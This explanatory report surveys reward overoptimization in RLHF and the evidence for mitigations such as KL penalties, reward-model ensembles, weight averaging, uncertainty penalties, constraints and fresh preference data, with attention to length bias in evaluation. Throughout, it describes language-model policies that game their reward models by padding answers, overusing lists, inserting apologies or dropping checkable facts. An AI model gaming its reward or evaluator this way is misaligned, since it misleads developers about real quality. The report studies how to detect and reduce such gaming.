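# Which Reward Overoptimization Mitigations Hold Up at Frontier Scale: The Evidence and How to Judge It

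## What reward overoptimization is and how it is measured

Reward overoptimization occurs when further training of a language model keeps raising the score its answers earn while their real quality stalls or falls. Developers rarely have a direct measure of the quality they want, so they train against a proxy reward, a score that tracks quality well on some answers and badly on others. Enough training steers the model toward answers that score higher than their quality warrants. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

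The best-documented case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to raise the score of a second model fitted to human preferences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT and treats it as one of several stages in current training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists overoptimization as a near-synonym of reward hacking, but the distinction is useful. Reward hacking means that a model scores well by exploiting an error in the reward, and overoptimization is the aggregate effect of this, visible as an average over many prompts.

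### The RLHF pipeline

RLHF has three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model trained to predict text on examples of good answers, so that it responds to instructions. People then compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the policy, to raise the score the reward model gives its responses. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers read a post with two candidate summaries and picked the better one, and the released dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons.

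The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in strength. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂ with scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂):

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%. The reward model is itself a language model, with an added layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to minimize, on average over all the pairs,

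loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

where y_c is the response the person chose and y_r the one they rejected. A pair in the right order by two points contributes 0.13 to the loss, and a pair in the wrong order by two points contributes 2.13. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 3 means nothing by itself.

In the last step the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Most implementations as of 2026, according to Lambert, also subtract a KL penalty. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model it started from. To compute it, one takes responses sampled from the policy and averages the logarithm of the ratio between their probability under the policy and their probability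 under the reference model. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. With the penalty, the reward for a response becomes

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π and π_ref are the two probabilities and λ sets the price of movement. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the charge. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model saw in its own training.

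A reward model can also improve answers without further training of the policy. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. This too shifts the distribution of answers away from the starting model, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 1.8 nats for n = 16, and each doubling adds about 0.7 nats once n is large.

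### Overoptimization with human judges

Stiennon and colleagues measured overoptimization using human comparisons. They trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty so that some policies stayed close to the starting model and others moved far from it. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, the labelers' preferences fell below the reward model's predictions, and under the heaviest, reward and human preference were negatively correlated.

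The errors behind such a curve can be simple. The same team asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When the edits shortened a summary, the team's larger reward model scored the edited version higher in about two thirds of cases, while human judges preferred it in about three quarters, which suggests that the model was biased toward longer summaries. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A few stray apologies in the training data do little harm, but a policy trained to raise its score will produce them everywhere.

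Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but poorly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets more proxy reward on new prompts as well as training prompts. Because the problem is in the reward, scoring held-out prompts with the same reward model will not reveal it.

Optimizing an imperfect proxy can make the true reward rise and then fall, but the true reward can also improve steadily or decline immediately. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case without a fall, in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is then wrong, but the ranking is still correct, so best-of-n can do no harm. The effect of optimization depends on whether the proxy's errors favor the same behavior that optimization favors. The rise and fall also occurs outside classic RLHF. In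 *Rubric Dropout* (2026), whose rewards come from written grading criteria, the independent score in a medical run peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined while the proxy climbed to 72%.

### The gold-model experiment

Human judgment is too expensive for tracing these curves in detail. The training data for the Reddit summaries took thousands of labeler hours, and a full study needs new judgments at every stage of optimization for every model size, with enough each time to detect small differences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model, whose score they defined as true quality within the experiment. This model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and OpenAI had built it for its InstructGPT work.

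For each pair of responses from the policy, the researchers labeled the one the gold model scored higher as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons and held back a tenth for validation. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000, then optimized policies against each proxy and measured the gold score during optimization. The standard policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and one set of runs used a policy of 6 billion. All the models belonged to the GPT-3 family. The reinforcement learning runs used proximal policy optimization (PPO) without a KL penalty, except in the experiment that tested one.

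Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α governs the early improvement and β the losses that eventually outweigh it, though their values differ between the methods and between proxies. The researchers found these forms by trial and error, without deriving them from theory, and the second formula cannot hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the gold scores well when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000.

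The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β with a height of α²/4β. A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at which the maximum occurs. If α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, values chosen here for easy arithmetic, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, with a gold reward of 0.625. Reaching it takes about 1,400 samples per prompt.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
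|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.49 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 0.625 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.58 |

Sixteen samples already give almost four fifths of the attainable gain, and using more than forty times the best n loses only 7% of it. The curve is nearly flat around its peak, so two methods that stop at different points there can look alike unless the evaluation is precise.

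The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions, and results for any single prompt are much rougher. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response that a small proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which had a far higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, and the gold score rose back to 0.55.

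Gao and colleagues trace the two coefficients to two kinds of error. Suppose first that the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among responses with proxy score s, the expected gold reward is

s × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, the gold reward rises half as much as the proxy reward, but it never falls. Noise alone therefore doesn't explain the observed decline. The paper's main candidate explanation is that the proxy fails outside the range of its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The paper attributes the noise effect mainly to α and the out-of-range failures mainly to β. A commenter on Gao's online summary of the paper doubted that the effects separate so neatly, and Gao, posting as leogao,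 conceded that the boundary is blurry beyond the pure noise case.

### What moves the curve

Larger proxy reward models gave better results. With the policy and the data held fixed, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size, and β fell as size increased. In reinforcement learning, the same α fit every size and only β fell. The reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point before quality starts to fall.

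More preference data also helped, though the coefficients followed a less regular trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training for four passes over a dataset gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over four times as much data raised it substantially.

Policy size mattered less than the researchers had expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The comparison covers only two sizes, and leogao called the evidence "very preliminary".

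The result on KL penalties bears most directly on mitigation. At a given divergence, a penalty raised a policy's proxy score but not its gold score. Runs with and without a penalty followed the same curve of gold reward against divergence, and the penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on it, much as early stopping would. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings fixed before a run), and in the online discussion leogao expressed less confidence in it than in the paper's other results. Lambert, by contrast, asserts as a general rule that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues' result counts against that rule in the setting they tested, but given their caveat, it does not settle the question for other settings.

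KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing different kinds of optimization. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement, since some changes to a policy add distance without affecting either reward. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. A claim that one method does better "at equal KL" is therefore informative only when both methods use KL in the same way.

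The formula also yields a prediction about collecting new preferences during training. Suppose developers split a run of total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

gold reward = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain over a single round is βd log k. Retraining would therefore offset the losses that β describes but not those in α. The team derived the formula without running the experiment and expected it to break down for very short rounds.

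All of these results measure how far a proxy diverges from another model, so they cannot reveal the gold model's own errors in judging what people want. leogao distinguishes three gaps: the reward model is less valid on unfamiliar responses, it captures its training data imperfectly, and the data may not reflect what people intended. Comparison with a gold model reveals the first two. He thought the third plausibly accounted for most of the difficulty of specifying the right objective. The paper also warns that its fitted laws may fail for policies that can strategically manipulate a reward model, which the policies it tested were too weak to do.

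### The families of mitigation

A mitigation is a change to the reward, the optimizer or the training procedure meant to reduce overoptimization. The survey by Wang and colleagues covers dozens, and most of those proposed for RLHF belong to one of eight families.

- KL penalties and other limits on movement keep the policy near a reference model, or near the kinds of response that the reward model's training data covered.
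- Early stopping ends the run when a warning sign appears, such as a fall in an independent quality score.
- Ensembles combine the scores of several reward models, often by taking a low one, while weight averaging merges the parameters of several reward models into one.
- Uncertainty penalties estimate how unreliable a score is and subtract more where the estimate is worse.
- Reward shaping transforms the score before the policy trains on it, for instance by capping it so that very high values bring little extra benefit.
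- Constraints take one objective, such as harmlessness, out of the combined score and hold it to a fixed limit.
- Fresh preference data, gathered on the current policy's responses, lets developers retrain the reward model where the policy now operates.
- Larger or more robust reward models reduce the errors themselves, through more parameters, more varied data or training that suppresses cues such as length.

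Published success is weak evidence that one of these techniques is worth adopting. Lambert observes that many techniques beyond the basic KL penalty appear in the literature but are dropped from the next generation of models, often because they were used to stabilize one experimental setup.

### What "holds up at frontier scale" means

Testing whether a mitigation holds up at frontier scale requires a measurement, a comparison, a margin and a model size. In this report, a mitigation holds up if a large policy trained with it has higher true quality than one trained with a tuned baseline, by more than chance would produce.

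Measuring true quality requires a judge that was not used in training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgments together with adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. A lower proxy score or a smaller KL divergence is not sufficient evidence of improvement, because a policy can achieve either without giving better answers.

A tuned baseline is the ordinary method, given the same search over settings and stopping points as the new one. Without that tuning, a KL penalty appears to solve overoptimization when it is compared with an unpenalized run that continues well past its peak. Gao and colleagues found that, in their setting, the penalty had no advantage in gold reward over the same run stopped at the right moment.

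Two runs with identical settings end at different levels of quality if they use different seeds (the random starting state of a run). A mitigation's gain has to exceed the spread across several such runs to be distinguished from chance.

Frontier scale refers to the models and training budgets of leading developers' released systems, which, based on public information, means roughly 200 billion parameters or more. The largest policy in the gold-model experiment had 6 billion, about a thirtieth of that. A gain at 6 billion parameters that meets the other three conditions is good evidence about models of that size, but whether it holds at frontier scale has to be tested separately.

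## What small studies with synthetic gold rewards found about each mitigation

Most advice on reducing reward overoptimization comes from a few experiments published between 2023 and 2025. Nearly all of them used a gold reward model, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did. The largest policy of known size had 1.4 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the rough threshold of 200 billion for frontier scale. Researchers studied ensembles the most, and several later methods try to get the same benefits with less compute.

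### Conservative ensembles

Reward models trained from different seeds tend to give similar scores to ordinary responses and different scores to unusual ones. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used these differences as a warning that a score may be wrong. The study trained several reward models on the same preferences, so that a policy that found an error in one model would still have to score well on the others.

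The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold model 7 billion. The proxy reward models came in three sizes (7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters), and most results come from the 44-million size. For each of 46,000 instructions, the starting policy wrote two responses and the gold model picked the better one. Human annotators often disagree on a quarter of such pairs or more, so the researchers also made a noisy version of the dataset with 25% of the labels flipped. Each ensemble had five members, trained with different seeds that changed only the initial values of the layer that outputs the score and the order of the training data.

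The researchers compared three rules for combining the scores R₁ to R_k of an ensemble with k members:

mean: R = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k

worst case: R = the lowest of R₁, …, R_k

uncertainty-weighted: R = mean − w × variance

The variance measures how much the members' scores for a response differ, and w sets how heavily that disagreement is penalized. The table applies the rules to two invented responses, with w = 0.5.

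| Response | True quality | Scores from five models | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 2.0 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Answer that exploits one model | 1.5 | 5.0, 1.5, 1.6, 1.4, 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The mean ranks the second response higher because one inflated score outweighs four accurate ones. Both conservative rules rank the sound answer higher, but they also reduce the reward for a good response when one model wrongly gives it a low score.

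In best-of-n sampling, the researchers drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. All three rules finished above the average gold reward of the single models, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy labels. The two conservative rules showed no overoptimization in either case, but the mean rule did with noisy labels. This was a fairly mild test, because the researchers found overoptimization hard to observe over this range without label noise, and Gao and colleagues had sampled almost five times as many responses.

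The gains look smaller as win rates. Under noisy labels, the gold model scored the uncertainty-weighted ensemble's choice higher than a single reward model's on 58% of prompts, where 50% would mean no difference. Both figures also compare scores at the end of a fixed sampling budget. If the single reward model's gold score had already peaked, its final score reflects a decline that a developer could have avoided by sampling less.

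Overoptimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Over 3,000 steps of PPO without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped the remaining overoptimization without notably reducing gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. These results support combining a conservative ensemble with a small KL penalty much more than they support using an ensemble alone.

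The main PPO comparison averages three seeds and uses the penalty that worked best for each method, so the baselines were partly tuned. The uncertainty-weighted policies beat those trained on single reward models on 60% of prompts with clean labels and 63% with noisy ones. Most of the other PPO results used one seed, because the researchers saw little variation between runs. These include an extended run of 10,000 steps, from which the team concluded that ensembles remove the need for early stopping, a broad claim given that the reward models had 44 million parameters.

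In PPO runs with noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5 times under the mean rule but by only a fifth under the uncertainty-weighted rule, as the method assumes. Ensembles of four members did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and five did little better than four. Ensembles also helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy. At that size, the uncertainty-weighted rule won 63% of comparisons after PPO and 74% in best-of-n.

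Validation loss did not predict which reward models would be overoptimized. Among the 44-million-parameter models, the one with the highest loss on held-out comparisons showed no overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, while others with lower losses did.

When the researchers asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained against a single reward model named Seattle-Tacoma and then repeated several times that it was a major hub. The two policies trained with the conservative rules avoided the repetition, but one put the same airport 43 miles away and the other about 70 miles east of the city. Combining the scores of the five reward models can't reveal a wrong distance if none of them can detect it.

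### Errors that every member shares

Averaging removes only the errors on which the models differ. Suppose each member's score is the true quality q, plus an error s common to all members, plus an individual error eᵢ that averages zero. The mean score is then

q + s + (e₁ + … + e_k) / k

As k grows, the last term shrinks toward zero, but s stays the same. If a single model's error has a variance of 1 and the members share 60% of it, an ensemble of five reduces the variance to 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68, and adding more members can't bring it below 0.6.

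The conservative rules have the same weakness. Suppose all five models overrate a response with a true quality of 1.0, scoring it 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.0. The mean is 4.0, the lowest score is 3.9 and the uncertainty-weighted score rounds to 4.0. Because the models agree, penalizing disagreement barely lowers the score. Under every rule, this response beats the sound answer in the table, which is twice as good.

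Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, investigated how much error reward models share in practice. Two of their three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant, used preferences from human annotators instead of a synthetic gold model. The third rewarded summaries for factual consistency with a source document. At each of three sizes, the team pretrained five T5 models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each into five reward models per task, for a total of 25 per task and size. An ensemble could therefore contain models with different pretraining, or models that differed only in fine-tuning, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

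The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, but they often disagreed when the team used them to select responses. With reward models of 3 billion parameters and 16 candidate summaries, two models scored the same summary highest 57% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run, and 40% of the time if they came from different runs. Models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed therefore probably share more errors than models from different pretraining runs.

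Pretraining diversity also improved the selected responses. The next table shows the share of prompts on which a larger reward model, T5-XXL, preferred the best of 64 Reddit summaries to a summary from the starting policy. The ensembles have five members and use the mean rule.

| Reward model size | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
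| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

Reward model size mattered more than ensembling. Five 220-million-parameter models had a lower win rate than one 770-million-parameter model (72.1% against 79.2%), despite having more parameters in total. Five 770-million-parameter models roughly tied with one of 3 billion. Ensembles compared better on the assistant task, where five 770-million-parameter models had a win rate of 79.2%, against 77.9% for one 3-billion-parameter model. T5-XXL was trained on the same preferences as the models it judged, so shared errors may inflate all these figures.

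In reinforcement learning, the T5-XXL score fell while the training objective kept improving. This happened most often with single reward models, and with pretraining ensembles it happened only at the smallest reward model size. On the Reddit task at that size, lowering the KL coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01 reduced the score from −0.46 to −1.78 with a single model. A pretraining ensemble made the drop smaller but didn't prevent it, with the score falling from −0.34 to −0.82.

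Eisenstein and colleagues also ranked the combining rules differently. The gaps between rules were small, but the mean usually came at or near the top, and the worst-case rule was inferior overall. Taking the lowest score also causes a technical problem, because training depends only on score differences. One member may score every response to a prompt two points lower than the others do, and it would then nearly always supply the minimum. To address this, the team added a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

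The clearest evidence of shared error is five changes in the outputs that the ensembles failed to prevent, because the reward models in each ensemble all scored them as improvements. In the assistant task, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the model's responses were. The Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the original post. In the factual-consistency task, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, presumably because a vaguer summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

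The paper's explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for responses far from the training data. Optimization can push the policy toward those distant responses, where all the ensemble's members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### Cheaper substitutes for an ensemble

An ensemble of five reward models has to run all five on every response. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) instead used one language model with three scoring layers, or heads, that had different initial values, and took the lowest of the three scores as the reward. Their policy and proxy reward model each had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. They averaged results over three seeds per method.

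With ordinary PPO, gold reward showed the usual rise and fall. With the multi-head model, it fell much less and reached about the same level as with three separate reward models. The multi-head model also used far less memory and needed one pass over the training data instead of three. The paper reports these results as curves and gives no numerical margin to compare with the variation between seeds.

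Ahmed and colleagues chose three members based on a misreading. They cite Coste and colleagues as finding no gain from a fourth or fifth member, but the earlier paper reports a noticeable gap between three and four. There is also reason to expect heads that read the same internal features to share more of their errors. Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that, on summarization, the uncertainty of such heads was only weakly related to the model's actual error. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that their more open-ended questions explain the different result. Their comparison does not include an ensemble whose members had different pretraining, the type that performed best for Eisenstein and colleagues.

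Weight averaging also reduces the ensemble to one model, which takes no more compute to run than a single reward model. In *WARM*, Rame, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model and averaged each parameter across them. Averaging two unrelated networks usually produces a useless one, but models with a common pretraining often remain accurate when averaged. On summarization, a policy trained with the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with a single reward model.

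That win rate is well above the 63% that Coste and colleagues reported for PPO, but the tasks and models differ, and such a win rate depends on how far the losing policy had overoptimized. The method also relies on shared pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues identified as a source of errors that reward models share. It leaves only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalize. Google nonetheless used weight-averaged reward models to train Gemma 3.

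A lightweight uncertainty penalty needs only one reward model from the start. Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. The last layer of a reward model multiplies a list of internal features, f, by learned weights. Training data determine some of those weights precisely and others hardly at all. If the matrix Σ describes the remaining uncertainty about the weights, the variance of a response's score is

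fᵀ Σ f

Suppose the weight on one feature has a variance of 0.01, the weight on another has a variance of 1, and the two weights are independent. A response with a value of 3 on the first feature alone has a score variance of 0.09. A response with the same value on the second feature alone has a score variance of 9, so a penalty on uncertainty discourages the policy from relying on the second feature. Calculating the variance adds little computation to scoring.

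As Eisenstein and colleagues point out, this approach covers only the uncertainty from limited preference data, not errors in the features. If the pretrained model represents a true statement and a plausible false one identically, both receive the same score and the same penalty.

### One formula behind the uncertainty rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the three ensemble rules from a single principle. The paper treats the reward for a response as a probability distribution, such as the spread of scores across an ensemble. It then imagines an adversary who can shift this distribution toward low values, at a price of λ per unit of KL divergence from the original. Under the adversary's best choice, the remaining reward is

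R = −λ log E[exp(−r/λ)]

where r is the uncertain reward and E denotes the average over the original distribution. When λ is very large, the adversary cannot afford to change anything and R equals the mean. As λ approaches zero, R approaches the lowest score. In between, R is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with w = 1/(2λ). The match is exact if the distribution is normal.

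For the invented response that exploited one model, with a mean score of 2.2 and a lowest score of 1.4, the formula gives 2.11 at λ = 10, 1.71 at λ = 1 and 1.50 at λ = 0.1. The uncertainty-weighted rule at λ = 1 gives 1.22, below all five scores. One outlier makes the distribution far from normal, so the approximation is too low.

The paper suggests using the KL coefficient from training as λ, which would leave one fewer setting to tune. Coste and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.01, which would make w 50, a hundred times the 0.5 that worked for them. The paper allows the two coefficients to differ and suggests that a freely tuned w may compensate for inaccurate uncertainty estimates. Those estimates are rough, since the variance across five ensemble members has a typical relative error of about 71%.

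The analysis is theoretical, so it clarifies what each rule assumes but does not show which one produces a better policy. It also does not solve the problem of shared error. For the response that all five models overrated, every value of λ gives a reward between 3.9 and 4.0.

### Constraints and fresh preferences

Constrained RLHF applies when the reward combines several scores. Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. With fixed weights, the policy keeps earning reward for raising each score, even after further increases stop improving the response. A constraint sets a limit c on one score, r₂, while the policy continues to improve another, r₁. In its simplest form, the training reward is

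r₁ − m(r₂ − c)

The multiplier m rises while the average of r₂ is above the limit c and falls while it is below. Choosing c is difficult because, as with early stopping, a developer needs an independent measure of quality to find the point at which a higher r₂ stops helping. The advantage over early stopping is that the other score can keep improving.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested fresh preference data by repeating the RLHF cycle four times. In each round, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new reward model and ran PPO for 6,000 steps. The policy had only 410 million parameters and the reward models 70 million or 160 million, but every configuration had eight seeds except one, which had four.

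The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed over successive rounds of reward model training and policy optimization. Improvement leveled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero at KL divergences above about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive at high divergences. The best results came from training each reward model on all the preferences collected so far and restarting the policy from its original fine-tuned state.

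Part of that gain comes from having more data, since the fourth reward model was trained on four times as many comparisons as the first. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first, so the freshness of the data helped too. The runs used a KL coefficient of 0.0001, a hundredth of the value Coste and colleagues used with their ensembles, so the experiment does not show how much retraining adds to a well-chosen penalty.

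Restarting was important because overoptimized policies were hard to repair. When each round continued from the previous policy, average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated retraining predicts a gain proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds, which fits the diminishing returns. However, the formula assumes that the policy continues from round to round, and that version failed here. The rounds in that version may have been too long, since the formula also predicts a loss from any round that runs far past its peak.

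Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from successive rounds. At 70 million parameters, neither averaging their scores nor averaging their weights beat using the latest model alone. At 160 million, the mean and worst-case ensembles improved substantially and approached the results of pooling all the data. The weight-averaging result is only a loose test of Rame and colleagues' method, because the averaged models were trained on responses from different policies.

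### The experiments side by side

The table below gives the size, judge and number of seeds behind the main results. Sizes are parameter counts (M for million, B for billion).

| Mitigation | Study | Policy | Reward model | Judge | Seeds | Claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty alone | Coste and colleagues | 1.4B | One of 44M | 7B gold model | 1 PPO seed for each of 5 reward models | A coefficient of 0.2 stops the decline, at a marked cost in gold reward |
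| Uncertainty-weighted ensemble with a small KL penalty | Coste and colleagues | 1.4B | Five of 44M | 7B gold model | 3 PPO seeds | No decline; 63% win rate against single models with noisy labels |
| Ensemble with different pretraining, best-of-64 | Eisenstein and colleagues | 770M | Five of 3B | T5-XXL reward model | 5 pretraining seeds, with 5 fine-tuning seeds each | 90.0% win rate over the starting policy, against 85.3% for a single model |
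| Three heads on one model | Ahmed and colleagues | 1.3B | One of 1.3B | 6.7B gold model | 3 | Gold reward similar to that of three separate models |
| Retraining on all preferences for four rounds | Wolf and colleagues | 410M | 70M or 160M | 7B gold model | 8 | Higher gold reward, leveling off after about three rounds |
| Averaging the weights of successive reward models | Wolf and colleagues | 410M | 70M | 7B gold model | 8 | No gain over the latest reward model alone |

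## Checking whether the evaluation measured a real improvement

Every judge in the table above is a reward model, so each reported gain is a rise in another model's score. That score can rise without a real improvement, either because responses got longer or because the judge makes the same mistakes as the training reward. Human judges catch only some of these false gains. Readers can find signs of most false gains in a paper, and checking for most of them takes fairly little effort.

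### Longer responses

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's gain comes from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains long, human-labeled answers to open questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations with synthetic labels.

The researchers grouped responses by length into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and compared the average reward in each bin before and after PPO. Suppose short responses earn a reward of 0 and long ones earn 1, both before and after training. If the share of long responses rises from 20% to 80%, the policy's average reward rises by 0.6, but the gain within each bin is zero. The win rates in the table are against the starting policy, as scored by a simulated judge built from OpenAI models.

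| Dataset | Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | Share of reward gain left at equal length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Singhal and colleagues conclude that PPO's improvement disappears in two of the three settings, WebGPT and RLCD, when only outputs of similar length are compared. That describes WebGPT well, but RLCD kept about a quarter of its gain. On WebGPT and Stack, few responses had the same length before and after training, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a KL coefficient three times as large, which kept the policy closer to its starting point. WebGPT then kept 15% of its gain. All these gains are in proxy reward, so they show how the policy raised its score but not whether the longer answers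 were better.

The last column comes from runs in which the team replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The length-only formula gives a reward of 1 to a response of the target length L and 0.5 to a response half that long. Policies trained on this formula did about as well with the simulated judge as those trained on a learned reward. Token count alone doesn't explain the judge's preferences, because on WebGPT the length-trained policy won 56% of the time with an average of 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight samples from the starting policy won 48% with an average of 141. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding and pushed the policy toward more descriptive answers. Since a policy trained only on length can beat the starting policy, such a win is weak evidence that a reward model taught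 anything beyond length.

A length-controlled win rate corrects for length statistically. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes length-controlled evaluation as widely adopted. One way to compute such a rate is to fit the judge's choices with the formula

P(new response preferred) = σ(a + b × difference in length)

where σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model and b measures how much each extra token sways the judge. Setting the difference to zero gives σ(a), the estimated win rate at equal length. Suppose a new policy wins 60% of comparisons with responses that are 100 tokens longer, and b is 0.003. A win rate of 60% corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. Length accounts for 0.30 of that, and the remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of 53%.

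The length correction treats the whole effect of length as bias, so it also removes the benefit of useful detail. If nearly all the new responses are longer than the old ones, the estimate at equal length is an extrapolation. The correction also doesn't adjust for other surface features, such as lists and apologies.

Some gains remain after controlling for length. In summarizing Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues found that this control lowered their policies' win rate against human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, but people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries about 65% of the time.

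Length bias can also hide the benefit of a mitigation. On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues standardized the reward using its recent average and spread, which cut the average response from 230 tokens to 128. The simulated judge preferred these shorter responses to those from ordinary PPO 49% of the time, a statistical tie. The larger KL coefficient gave an average of 120 tokens and a win rate of 45%. If the judge favors length, as the researchers warn it may, both win rates understate the quality of the shorter responses.

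### Judges that share the reward's errors

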